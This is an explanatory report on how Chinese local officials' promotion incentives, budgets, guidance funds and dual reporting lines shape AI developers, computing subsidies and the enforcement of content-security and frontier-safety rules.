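# How Local Government Incentives in China Shape AI Companies, Computing and Safety Enforcement

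## Who governs AI in China, and what is left to local governments?

In China, the leadership of the Communist Party and the State Council, the central cabinet, set national goals for artificial intelligence (AI), and central agencies write the rules. Provinces, cities and urban districts carry out most of those rules. They also invest in AI companies and pay part of the companies' computing bills. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments. According to Asia Society's *Provincial Leaders* (2024), they are largely responsible for interpreting central directives, adapting them to local conditions and spending the money to implement them.

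### Levels of government and who appoints their leaders

China has four levels of government below the centre: provinces, prefecture-level cities, counties and urban districts, and townships. "Local government" here means the first three. Beijing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of a province, so they answer directly to the centre, whereas Hangzhou is under the Zhejiang provincial government. Each level has a Party committee led by a secretary and a people's government led by a governor, mayor or district head. The secretary outranks the head of government.

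The *Organic Law of Local People's Congresses and Local People's Governments* (2022) makes a local government accountable to both the people's congress at its own level, which formally elects the governor or mayor, and the government one level up. In practice, the Party committee one level up decides who gets the job. The central leadership chooses provincial leaders, provincial committees choose city leaders, and city committees choose district leaders. Each local government's term is five years. Kostka and Yu (2015), who built a database of 898 municipal Party secretaries, note that these secretaries are the highest-ranking group that provincial personnel departments, rather than the centre, select.

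A city leader who wants a bigger job therefore has to impress a small number of superiors within a few years. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their field notes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that superiors assess regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation and social stability. How much an AI industry helps a leader get promoted is an empirical question.

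Some exceptions to the one-level rule are directly relevant to AI. The centre controls the top appointments in 15 "sub-provincial" cities, so it has a direct say over who runs Hangzhou, which is one of them, as well as Beijing and Shanghai. The Diplomat (2021) reported that leaders of sub-provincial cities are often on track for provincial posts. In 2016 the provincial personnel departments of Zhejiang and Guangdong also announced appointments of county and district leaders, two levels below them, which weakened cities' hold over their own districts.

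### Spending without matching revenue

Local governments spent 24.4 trillion yuan through their general public budgets in 2025, 85% of the national total, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). They raised half of this themselves, 12.2 trillion yuan, and the central government transferred another 10.2 trillion. Reserves, money from other local budgets and a deficit of 800 billion yuan covered the rest.

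Few large countries leave as much public spending to local governments as China does. Former finance minister Lou Jiwei points out in *China to Lift Share of Central Gov't Spending in New Five-Year Plan* (Chen, 2025) that national governments account for an average of 61% of public spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China's central government has accounted for around 14% over the past decade. The official recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for raising that share, and a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Fiscal Sciences proposed 30 to 40% by 2030.

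For years local governments filled part of the gap by selling land-use rights, but that income is shrinking with the property market. Revenue of the local government funds that collect it fell 8.2% in 2025, to 5.3 trillion yuan, and the Ministry of Finance put outstanding local government debt at 54.8 trillion yuan at year-end. Local governments keep a share of the value-added tax and corporate income tax that their companies pay, so fast-growing technology companies look like a possible replacement for land income. The benefit would mostly come later, because a young developer that is losing money pays little income tax. Budget totals show that local leaders are under financial pressure, but not whether that pressure is why they spend on AI.

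Some cities are also better off than the national average suggests. Shanghai collected 850 billion yuan in 2025 and spent 998 billion, according to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Finance's *General public budget revenue and expenditure of Shanghai Municipality in 2025* (2026). Its own revenue covered about 85% of its spending, compared with half for localities as a whole. Such a city can take risks on AI companies that a poor inland prefecture, dependent on transfers, can hardly take.

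### What the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT do

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the central internet regulator and the most important agency for AI rules. It is both a Party body and a state body. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) quotes the official description, "a single institution with two nameplates". Under its Party name, the CAC is the office of a cyberspace commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It began in 2011 as an office for managing online content, and later laws added cybersecurity, data security and personal information to its remit. The CAC led the drafting of the 2023 Interim Measures, the main binding rule on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). It also runs the filing procedure that services open to the public must complete before launch if they have their own model.

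The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, is interested in AI for growth and investment. A history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, traces the agency's rise to the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which convinced Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rule, in April 2023, required all training data and output to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was less strict. The NDRC signed it second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, and in China the order of signatures is one measure of bureaucratic influence. The NDRC has also promoted reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy. It coordinates "AI+", a national drive to spread AI through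 industry and public services. Provinces have turned that slogan into their own targets. Liaoning, in the north-east, plans an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy for manufacturing, electronics and software, and regulates telecommunications. It shares some AI rule-making with the CAC. In March 2025, the two agencies, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator jointly issued the rules on labelling AI-generated content. The CAC's notice on the labelling measures (2025) went to the provincial counterparts of all four.

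With so many signatories, it is not always clear who enforces what. Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026) studied enforcement duties over generative AI content and found that the responsibilities of the police, the cyberspace offices and the industry departments are vague and overlap, which weakens supervision. All three work at a research institute of the police ministry, which has a stake in how the duties are divided.

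### Two superiors for one local regulator

Article 83 of the Organic Law places a provincial department under the "unified leadership" of its provincial government and the "operational guidance or leadership" of the matching central ministry. Chinese officials call the ministry's line of authority *tiao* (strip) and the territorial authority *kuai* (block). Guidance is weaker than leadership, because a ministry that only guides can issue rules and standards and launch campaigns, while the provincial leadership decides on personnel and funding.

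Shanghai's industry department, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, for example, describes itself in its 2025 budget as a component of the city government. It applies national law on industry and drafts the city's own industrial policy. By contrast, the provincial offices of MIIT's telecommunications arm answer mainly to the ministry.

The cyberspace offices, which matter most for AI rules, are organs of the local Party committee. Shenzhen's cyberspace administration is the CAC's local outpost and reports to the city's Party committee (Ma 2024, *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*). Shanghai's cyberspace office, in its accounts for 2025, describes itself as a department of the city Party committee and says it manages online content "according to the requirements" of that committee. Beijing's office, in its budget for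 2026, lists enforcing national internet law among its duties, along with any tasks the city's Party committee and government assign. Guangzhou's office supervises cybersecurity and helps to promote core technology, according to its budget for 2024, so the same officials are responsible for both policing and development.

This causes no trouble when both superiors want the same thing. But suppose the CAC wants stricter testing of chatbots just as a company in which the province has invested heavily is about to launch one. The office takes its instructions on testing from the CAC, but its budget, staff and director's next post depend largely on the provincial leadership, which wants the launch to go ahead. The law does not specify which superior should prevail, and a delay or a lenient reading of a test result leaves little evidence.

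The central government has long known about this weakness. In *China's "Soft" Centralization*, Mertha (2005) studied an attempt to counter local protectionism, in which local governments shield local companies from national rules. The reform moved control of several regulators from cities and counties to the provinces. It reduced protectionism somewhat, but the provinces now controlled the regulators' staffing and budgets, and Mertha concluded that the provinces, rather than Beijing, had gained most.

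Since then Xi has tightened central control considerably. *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024), published by the US think tank FPRI, argues that his reforms have moved discretion over implementation from both central and local state bodies to the Party. This is a serious objection to any claim that local governments do as they please. The objection is weaker for online regulation, where the Party body nearest to the company is the local committee, which is also responsible for the local economy.

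Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the central CAC mainly sets rules and has devolved the vast majority of enforcement to local offices, but decides the most important cases itself. He gave the example of the 8 billion yuan fine on the ride-hailing company Didi. He added that local offices differ widely in competence, and that some of the strongest are in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

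### The frontier developers and their home cities

Frontier developers are the companies that train large general-purpose models near the best in China. The table lists seven.

| Developer | Main models | Home city | Provincial-level government |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Zhejiang |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Hangzhou | Zhejiang |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Beijing | Beijing |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Beijing | Beijing |
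| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Beijing | Beijing |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Shanghai | Shanghai |
| StepFun | Step | Shanghai | Shanghai |

Tencent, in Shenzhen, would add a fourth city to the list. Guangzhou's industry and informatisation bureau explains in its guide to model filing that filings pass from the provincial cyberspace office up to the CAC. A handful of provincial offices therefore deal with nearly all the strongest models. Creemers rates two of these offices among the most capable, so if enforcement turns out to be lenient in Beijing or Shanghai, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

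A province that is home to a leading AI company is not always permissive. After DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, Zhejiang authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. The Carnegie Endowment treats this as part of a national tightening of control over AI. Provincial and central interests seem to have coincided here, since both governments gain from keeping DeepSeek's staff and knowledge in China.

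### Content security and frontier risk

The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese AI policy uses it for two different aims. One is content security, which means keeping politically or legally forbidden material out of a model's output. The other is reducing frontier risk, the danger of severe harm from what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or from loss of human control over it. The aims partly overlap, since a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb serves both. But a model can pass every test on forbidden topics and still be very good at breaking into computers.

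Today's binding rules mainly address content security. Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) forbids output that incites subversion or separatism, harms the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains pornography or harmful falsehoods. It also requires developers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property. Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The measures therefore do not cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house, although frontier models can pose risks well before public launch.

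Frontier risk appears in official guidance. In September 2026, TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which categorizes risks and recommends measures. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the framework as non-mandatory. Sixteen companies also signed voluntary safety commitments around the time of R1's release.

Observers disagree about how fast this is changing. In Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin reports from conversations at the 2026 conference that regulators still concentrate on information control and pay little attention to weapons misuse, and that loss of control is largely absent from developers' priorities. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, saw a major shift since 2025 and a growing network of institutions able to test advanced models. But he found little public evidence that the most capable of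 them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has legal authority to demand a company's model before release. Without that authority, the developer decides whether to submit a model for testing.

A chatbot that insults the leadership embarrasses the city where its developer is based, and superiors judge that city's leaders partly on social stability. A cyberattack using the same company's model could happen anywhere in the world, years later. Local governments would therefore probably police what chatbots say about the leadership more eagerly than the risk of cyberattacks, even if the written rules treated both alike.

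Local incentives could shape Chinese AI at several points between a company's founding and the release of its models. Do they determine which companies grow, or do local governments mostly back companies that would have succeeded anyway? How much more computing can developers buy because cities subsidize it? Do local offices enforce central rules less strictly on the companies their leaders most want to keep?

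## Are local officials promoted for building an AI industry?

No study has yet shown that Chinese local leaders are more likely to be promoted if their area has a larger AI industry. Researchers have tested whether economic growth, tax revenue, personal connections or obedience to the centre helps leaders win promotion. Their data end in 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT made AI a priority for cities across the country. AI targets have since spread through local plans and work reports, but their effect on careers has to be inferred from the older findings, which partly contradict each other.

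### The promotion tournament

The promotion tournament is the theory that local leaders compete for promotion by outperforming their peers on measured results, above all economic growth. Economists proposed it to explain why officials who face no competitive elections worked so hard to grow their economies. Each level of government has far fewer top posts than the level below, so leaders must compete for them. A superior cannot easily observe how good a mayor is, but can compare the growth figures of neighbouring cities. A national boom or slump affects all of those cities, so a city that beats its neighbours may owe part of the difference to its leaders. If superiors promote the leaders with the best figures, every leader has a reason to attract investment.

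*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) provides the best-known early evidence. It compared the careers of China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 with the economic performance of their provinces. Leaders whose provinces did better were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. This pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise if well-connected politicians are posted to provinces that are about to grow.

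In *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim counted a provincial leader as connected if he or she had once worked in the same branch of government as one of the country's top politicians. Between 1993 and 2009, economic growth was correlated with promotion, and the correlation was stronger for connected leaders.

*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) reports a more damaging result. The researchers built a biographical database of the Central Committee, the body of senior officials from which the top leadership is drawn, to estimate which factors went with higher rank. They found no evidence that strong growth brought higher rank at any Party congress since the economic reforms began. Education, ties to top leaders and the revenue a province collected were all associated with rank. The findings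 may differ from Li and Zhou's partly because this study measured rank within the Party elite, while Li and Zhou measured whether officials got the next job.

The finding on revenue doesn't explain why local leaders would support young AI developers, which bring in little tax. A leader who wants to impress superiors with tax receipts would do better to attract a profitable factory.

### Provinces, cities and counties

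Most of these studies concern provincial leaders, but many of the officials who deal with AI companies run cities and urban districts. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) compared several levels of government and found that economic performance counts for more in promotions at the lower levels, while loyalty dominates near the top. One plausible reason is that a provincial Party secretary could become a rival or an ally in national politics, while a county head could not, so superiors are freer to choose county heads for competence.

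The evidence for cities is weaker than this suggests. In *Essays in Chinese political economy*, Michael Wiebe found no link between growth and promotion in data on the leaders of prefecture-level cities. Several published papers had reported one, so he reanalysed three of the main ones (Yao and Zhang 2015, Li and colleagues 2019, and Chen and Kung 2019). In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he concludes that the published results either depend on particular modelling choices or come from data errors.

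Wiebe points out that cities had a reason to pursue growth whether or not their leaders were promoted for it. A 1994 tax reform had shifted revenue to the central government, and growth would bring in money. He also leaves open the possibility that county leaders compete for promotion through growth. He found a correlation between growth and promotion among them, but does not regard it as strong evidence. Urban districts have the same administrative rank as counties, so this question also applies to the districts where AI companies have their offices.

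More recent work on cities conflicts with his result. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) finds that growth did predict the promotion of city leaders between 2004 and 2020, although the relationship weakened notably in the later years. Nobody has reconciled the two results. The safest reading is that growth was at best one of several influences on a city leader's career, and that its influence was declining before the AI boom began.

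### What superiors have rewarded since 2013

If growth now counts for less, another criterion may have replaced it. Luo and colleagues searched 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports and identified 115,679 policies that cities carried out between 2004 and 2020. They traced where each policy began and the order in which cities adopted it, then scored each city every year on innovation (policies that began locally) and compliance (policies that began at the centre).

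Both scores are averages across policies. A city's score on each policy is the number of cities that eventually adopted the policy divided by the city's place in the order of adoption. If 200 cities eventually adopt a central policy, the first to adopt it scores 200, the tenth scores 20 and the hundredth scores 2. A city therefore gets a high compliance score by being among the first to adopt central policies that later spread widely.

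Before 2013, a city leader whose innovation score was one standard deviation higher had an 8.2% higher chance of promotion, and compliance made no difference. After 2013, the reward for innovation disappeared, and a leader who was one standard deviation higher in compliance had a 7.8% higher chance of promotion. The pattern holds among leaders with the same local growth. The change coincides with Xi Jinping's first years in power, when he took personal charge of new central bodies that set policy.

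This finding is probably the most useful one for thinking about AI, because the national "AI+" drive is a central government policy. A mayor who publishes an AI+ plan within weeks of the drive's launch is doing what superiors rewarded in the years up to 2020. On this evidence, an early plan could help the mayor's career even if it never produced a successful AI company. But the evidence is a correlation, and well-connected leaders may both hear sooner what the central government wants and be promoted because of their connections.

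There is less evidence that leaders act out of fear. Xie (2025), in *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China*, writes that half-hearted implementation of presidential priorities can trigger an anti-corruption probe. But Luo and colleagues found no significant association between compliance and corruption investigations, either before or after 2013, though individual cases may exist.

### Short postings

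Local leaders often leave their posts before their five-year terms end. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that officials move between departments and places every three to five years. She interviewed venture capitalists, financial advisers and employees of AI companies in China, and concludes that officials favour investments that can make measurable progress by the officials' next review. Some also require a company to invest locally in return for public money.

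Annual targets shorten officials' planning horizon further. Each year a city government publishes a work report that reviews the past year and sets out plans for the next. A mayor who stays for four years has about four chances to present results. A signing ceremony with an AI company can go into the first report, but a research team that needs six years to produce a competitive model will finish under a later mayor, who will get the credit.

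Two findings suggest that successors drop their predecessors' projects. Luo and colleagues found that when the leader of the city where a local policy began moves on, adoption by other cities slows by 41.6% and does not recover in later years, even though the policy itself has not changed. The slowdown is largest when the departing leader was not promoted. The researchers' explanation is that leaders push their own policies for as long as they can claim the credit.

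Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, found something similar in the industries that cities choose to support. Cities normally support the same industries from one year to the next, but less so when a new Party secretary or mayor arrives. Leaders who come from another city tend to bring some of its target industries with them. In the year of a change, a city's choices also move closer to those of higher levels of government, perhaps because new leaders want to show loyalty early. An AI company that needs a decade of support could therefore lose it when a new mayor arrives.

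### Effort that superiors cannot see

Short postings make distant benefits unattractive to officials. Benefits that are hard to see create a separate problem. In their 1991 work on multitask incentives, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how a person with several duties responds when the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose an official divides ten units of effort between attracting AI companies (*a*) and preventing harm from their products (*h*). Each additional unit of effort on either task does less good than the last, so let the total value to the public be 10 × (√*a* + √*h*). This value is highest, at 44.7, when the official puts five units into each task.

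Superiors can count every company that arrives, but they rarely learn about accidents that were prevented. Suppose they therefore credit the official with only a third of the value of prevention. If the official spends *a* units on companies and *h* on prevention, the official's score is 10 × (√*a* + ⅓√*h*). Splitting the ten units evenly would score 29.8, while spending nine on companies and one on prevention would earn the highest possible score, 33.3. Shifting spending from prevention to companies in this way raises the official's score but reduces the value to the public from 44.7 to 40.

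If the superiors make AI a priority and double the credit for each company attracted, the official shifts further, to about 9.7 units on companies and 0.3 on prevention, and the public value drops to 36.4. The stronger reward makes the outcome worse, although the official works as hard as before. Holmström and Milgrom concluded from this kind of result that when an important duty is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable one or to give the two duties to different people. Their theory implies that it is risky for one office to both police technology and promote it, as Guangzhou's cyberspace office does.

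The example leaves out two important points, that officials may care about safety for its own sake and that a disaster is highly visible once it happens. But an official who expects to be in another city by then has less to fear from a disaster, so short postings and poor visibility reinforce each other.

Evidence suggests that superiors in China reward local officials for reported results. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, a working paper on city mayors, finds that local governments' own reports of how well they enforced the One Child Policy predicted a mayor's promotion, while a measure of enforcement that mayors could not manipulate did not. The paper favours the explanation that superiors sincerely wanted to promote good performers but underestimated how much the reported figures could be distorted. The same could happen with AI, because local governments often compile the figures on their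 own AI industry.

### AI in local targets in 2025 and 2026

Every province's main planning document for the five years to 2030 mentions AI. *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (People's Daily, 2026) reports more than 1,400 mentions across the 31 documents. Twenty-three provinces plan to improve computing infrastructure, 27 plan to build high-quality datasets, and 17 focus on models and algorithms. Only nine support general-purpose large models, the kind that frontier developers build.

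Many of the targets are for industry size. Shaanxi launched a plan in 2025 for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan within a decade, matching Liaoning's target, according to Xie. China Daily's *Shaoxing unveils AI development plan for 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) reported that Shaoxing, a city in Zhejiang, wants its core AI industries to bring in more than 70 billion yuan by 2030, with a wider cluster worth over 100 billion. The definitions probably differ, but because the same round number recurs, planners seem to choose it partly for how it sounds.

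Other targets are for computing. Hangzhou aimed to have more than 70 EFLOPS of total computing power in 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Hangzhou* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. A city can buy or attract that capacity within a single official's posting, whether or not anyone uses it well.

Work reports present AI results as government achievements. In January 2026, Xinhua, the state news agency, reviewed the provincial reports for 2025. Zhejiang reported about 680 billion yuan in core AI revenue, up by at least 20%. Guangdong reported 147 AI companies with the official "little giant" label for specialised small firms, more than any other province. Beijing reported having the most large models filed and online in the country. Unlike the other two provinces' figures, Beijing's reflects a regulatory procedure, since filing includes safety tests. A city that counts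 completed filings as an economic success gives its officials a reason to want more of them.

The most detailed set of targets is in the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *AI Development Plan for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period* (2026). Chongqing, a province-level city in the south-west, has none of the seven frontier developers discussed earlier. Its plan has 13 numerical indicators, each labelled "expected" or "binding". In Chinese planning, an expected indicator is an outcome the government hopes for, while a binding one is a commitment it is supposed to meet. The table gives six of the 13 indicators.

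| Indicator | 2025 | Target for 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Expected |
| AI computing capacity available for scheduling (PFLOPS) | 30,000 | 150,000 | Expected |
| Size of core industry | No figure | 250 billion yuan | Expected |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | Expected |
| Illegal information in training data | No figure | At most 5% | Binding |
| Model output that passes content checks | No figure | At least 90% | Binding |

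All 11 targets for growth, technology and use are "expected" rather than binding. The only two binding indicators are about content security. Chongqing has therefore made one kind of safety both measurable and compulsory, which complicates the view that officials chase industry and ignore safety. In the terms of the example above, content security is now among the duties that superiors can see. Frontier risk remains outside that group because it has no indicator. The plan discusses limits on highly autonomous AI agents and an emergency "circuit breaker", but attaches no number to either.

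A plan can set a target without making it part of any official's performance assessment. Fang and colleagues found that 48% of industrial policy documents from 2000 to 2022 set targets, but only 13% mentioned performance indicators for officials (18% among city governments). Chongqing's plan includes a mid-term and a final review, but these assess the plan itself, and it sets out no consequences for anyone who misses a target.

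Some provinces openly use assessments to choose officials. Jiangsu grades its cities every year on "high-quality development", and Huanqiu, a state-media website, described in 2026 how the province uses the results in personnel decisions. Local officials mostly cited conventional achievements: economic output, foreign trade, farm production and household incomes. Under that system, an AI company would help a Jiangsu leader at least indirectly, by adding output and investment.

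Two well-placed critics think growth still dominates in practice. The economist Huang Yiping, a dean at Peking University, says evaluation criteria have become more varied but GDP tends to outweigh the rest, in a translated interview from September 2025 (The East is Read, *Huang Yiping*). Two months earlier, the Party journal Qiushi blamed local overreach on "flawed performance metrics that prioritize short-term growth," according to Trivium China's *Qiushi article on involution and overcapacity hints at policy response* (2025). If they are right, local leaders value AI mainly as a fashionable way to raise GDP. However, neither offers data on promotions, and the statistical work points to a weaker role for growth than they describe.

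A direct test would compare the careers of leaders whose AI industries did well with those of similar leaders whose industries did not. This would be difficult even with good data. Most leaders who took office after ChatGPT's release have not had time to complete a five-year term, and leaders of cities with strong AI industries, such as Hangzhou, tend to be promoted anyway.

### Why cities copy central priorities

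Local governments' plans for AI look much alike, and Fang and colleagues offer the best evidence on why. They used language models to read about 3 million government documents and identified some 770,000 as industrial policy. For each city, industry and year, they recorded whether the city had a policy aimed at that industry and whether the province or the central government had one too.

Cities' target industries match their province's more closely than the central government's, as one would expect if city leaders care most about the superiors who appoint them. The match with the central government was largely insignificant before 2013 and clearly positive afterwards, in line with the shift towards compliance that Luo and colleagues found in promotions.

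Local leaders also copy more where competition for promotion is likely to be fiercer. Fang and colleagues measured competition by the number of cities in a province, since more cities mean more leaders trying to impress the same superiors. Leaders with personal ties to provincial officials, through a shared home town, college or former workplace, copied less, apparently because those ties made it safer to go their own way.

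Luo and colleagues help to explain why competition leads officials to imitate each other, when contestants would normally want to stand out. They found that city leaders who are close competitors for promotion adopt fewer of each other's policies, because copying a rival's idea adds to the rival's reputation. Adopting a central government policy does not have this drawback, so a mayor who would not copy a neighbouring city's AI scheme can safely adopt the same scheme once Beijing has endorsed it.

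Career incentives are not the only possible explanation. Cities may follow central priorities to get the grants and cheap loans that come with them, and all levels of government may react to the same event at the same time, as they did to ChatGPT. The match between cities and provinces is strongest within the same year, which is equally consistent with copying and with a common reaction. Fang and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have isolated the cause.

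Cities are also more likely to target industries in which they already have a relative strength, and richer cities do this more than poorer ones. Richer cities also follow the central and provincial governments less closely. Copying therefore explains the AI plans of cities with little AI industry better than it explains the support that Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou have given to frontier developers. Those three cities had the universities, engineers and technology companies to make AI a sensible choice even for a leader with no interest in promotion.

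## How does a government guidance fund work?

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a government sets up with public money to attract other capital to industries it chooses. Most of these funds put their money into smaller funds, whose managers buy shares in companies. Public money that reaches an AI company this way often comes with two conditions. The company must invest in the area that supplied the money, and it must buy back the investor's shares if it fails to list on a stock exchange by an agreed date.

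### From the budget to the company

Guidance funds spread because cities needed a new way to spend money on companies. *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*, an extract from the Fudan University economist's book on the Chinese economy, explains that cities used to subsidise companies directly from their budgets. In 2014 the central government revised the Budget Law and strictly limited such subsidies. Higher levels of government could also take back money that a city had left unspent for two years. Cities could still buy shares through a fund, and the money managed by guidance funds grew from about 40 billion yuan in 2013 to over 1 trillion in 2016.

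KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* describes the layers of funds in Haidian, the Beijing district around Peking and Tsinghua universities. In 2019 the district government set up an investment company, owned entirely by the district's state asset arm, with 6 billion yuan of capital. The company's guidance funds have since launched 47 sub-funds, and its direct funds, which buy shares in companies themselves, have made more than 50 investments. The newest direct fund, launched in February 2025, has a planned size of 10 billion yuan. Its only limited partner is a district-owned asset company, so it raises almost no outside capital at the fund level.

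Money from several levels of government can end up in the same fund. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, traced a national manufacturing fund whose shareholders include the finance ministry, the state tobacco company and a Beijing development zone. It supplied 29.93% of a sub-fund in Sichuan, just under the regulatory limit of 30%. The sub-fund bought shares in a medical technology company, a maker of smart meters and a display company. A private firm manages the sub-fund, but that firm is backed by a holding company owned by the provincial government, so a privately managed fund is not always independent of the state.

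A sub-fund is usually a limited partnership. The limited partners, including the parent fund, supply nearly all the money, and a general partner chooses the investments. Lan gives an example in which a limited partner puts in 1 million yuan for two years and the general partner charges a fee of 2%, or 20,000 yuan, each year. If the fund makes 500,000 yuan, the limited partner first gets back its 1 million yuan plus a baseline return of 8% a year, or 160,000 yuan in total. After that return and the fees, 300,000 yuan of profit remains, and the general partner keeps a fifth of it, or 60,000 yuan. Including fees, the general partner receives 100,000 yuan, and the limited partner ends up with 1.4 million. If the fund loses 500,000 yuan, the general partner still collects 40,000 yuan in fees.

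### Who picks the investments, and what they want

| Level | Who decides | What they mainly want |
|---|---|---|
| Parent fund | A management company, often state-owned, with officials observing or approving | Local jobs, tax and output, and no visible losses |
| Sub-fund | A general partner, private or state-backed | Fees, a share of profits and money for the next fund |
| Company | Founders and board | Money for staff and computing, on terms they can survive |

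Under national rules, local finance departments should usually stay out of a fund's daily operations, but practice varies. Li and Ban cite a survey in which finance departments or state asset regulators sat in as observers at 31% of guidance funds, gave final approval at 29% and joined the investment committee at 25%. So at a substantial minority of funds, officials can block an investment that the professional managers favour. Small cities often hand the job of running a fund to a private company because they lack the staff to do it themselves.

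Officials also judge investments by more than profit. Liang Sumin, a partner at Inno Investment Bank, told KrASIA that state investors calculate what a deal will add to employment, tax revenue, GDP and fixed assets. Many deals need approval at what he called a "secretary-level meeting".

A private general partner gains a lot from one big success and loses little from a failure, which encourages risk. State limited partners discourage it. Suppose a fund invests 10 million yuan in each of ten companies. Nine fail and one returns 200 million, so the fund has doubled its money. A private investor would be delighted, but an official may have to explain nine losses of public money. Two fund executives told Olcott (2024), a *Financial Times* correspondent, that state limited partners had asked managers to guarantee returns of 6 to 8% a year. Some state investors also capped managers' pay or halved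 their fees, so managers had less to gain from risky investments. Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025) reports that the State Council responded with guidelines that call for more tolerance of failure.

Some fund managers are able to keep officials out of investment decisions. One told Li and Ban that this suits both sides, because an official who had no part in a decision is less likely to take the blame if the company fails.

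### Local reinvestment requirements

A local reinvestment requirement (*fantou*) obliges a fund or company that takes a local government's money to bring a set amount of investment to that area. In Ningbo, a port city in Zhejiang, a sub-fund must invest at least 120% of the parent fund's contribution in local companies, down from 150% in 2019, according to Li and Ban. If the parent fund contributes 1 billion yuan, the sub-fund must invest at least 1.2 billion in Ningbo, even if there are better companies in Shanghai. Elsewhere the ratio has ranged from 100% to 200%, but it has moved towards the lower end, partly because poorer places do not have enough good companies to invest in.

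How much this rule constrains a fund depends on its other investors. If Ningbo's billion makes up 30% of the sub-fund, the manager must invest 36% of the fund's capital in Ningbo and can invest the rest anywhere. But if four cities each supply a quarter of the money and each require local investment worth 120% of their contribution, the requirements add up to 120% of the fund's capital. The manager can then satisfy all four only if they count money from investors outside the fund or count the same project more than once.

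Fund managers increasingly have to satisfy several governments at once. Jin Yuhang, whose firm Dingxing Quantum invests in AI and semiconductors, said in Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2025) that 90% of his limited partners now represent state capital and that he felt he had become a "Minister of Investment Promotion". Foshan, in Guangdong, pays managers extra for investing more locally than it requires. Under its 2019 rules, a manager whose local investment reaches 150% of the required amount can keep up to 40% of the profits above a benchmark, or half if it passes 200%.

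A manager who runs out of good local companies can try to persuade one from elsewhere to open an office or factory in the city. The company then has to meet the requirement. Suppose an AI developer has 200 million yuan from private investors and must spend 60 million of it on rent, sales and administration. It can spend the other 140 million on research, meaning researchers and computing. A city-backed fund offers another 100 million yuan on condition that the company spends 120 million in the city within three years.

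If the developer accepts, it has 240 million yuan left after fixed costs, but it must put half of that into a local subsidiary. Perhaps 50 million of the local spending pays for engineers and servers it needed anyway, while the other 70 million goes to a building, a showroom and sales staff. That leaves 170 million yuan for research, only 30 million more than it would have had without the city's 100 million, and the developer has given up shares for the full amount. If less than 20 million of the local spending were useful for research, the developer would have done more research by refusing the money.

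A developer that already has its offices and staff in the city could meet the same condition with spending it had planned anyway, leaving the full 240 million for research. The requirement should cost a Beijing developer little when the money comes from Beijing, and much more when it comes from a distant city trying to build an AI industry. Wang reports that companies often put resources into visible short-term projects rather than longer-term work to meet these targets. Her evidence comes from interviews, which can show that research loses resources but not how much.

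### Redemption clauses

A redemption clause requires a company or its founder to buy back an investor's shares if the company misses a target, usually a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. According to ECGI's *Redemption rights in Chinese VC deals*, the price is often the original investment plus 8 to 15% interest a year. *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market* (Yue, 2024) describes a 2019 deal in which Shenzhen Capital Group, whose largest shareholder is the city government, invested 200 million yuan in a company that had four years to list. At the typical 8 to 15%, with simple interest, a company that missed such a deadline would owe 264 to 320 million yuan just after failing to raise money on the stock market.

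An investor with a redemption clause keeps a shareholder's gains if the company succeeds. If it does not, the investor can claim repayment as a lender would, whereas an ordinary shareholder loses money.

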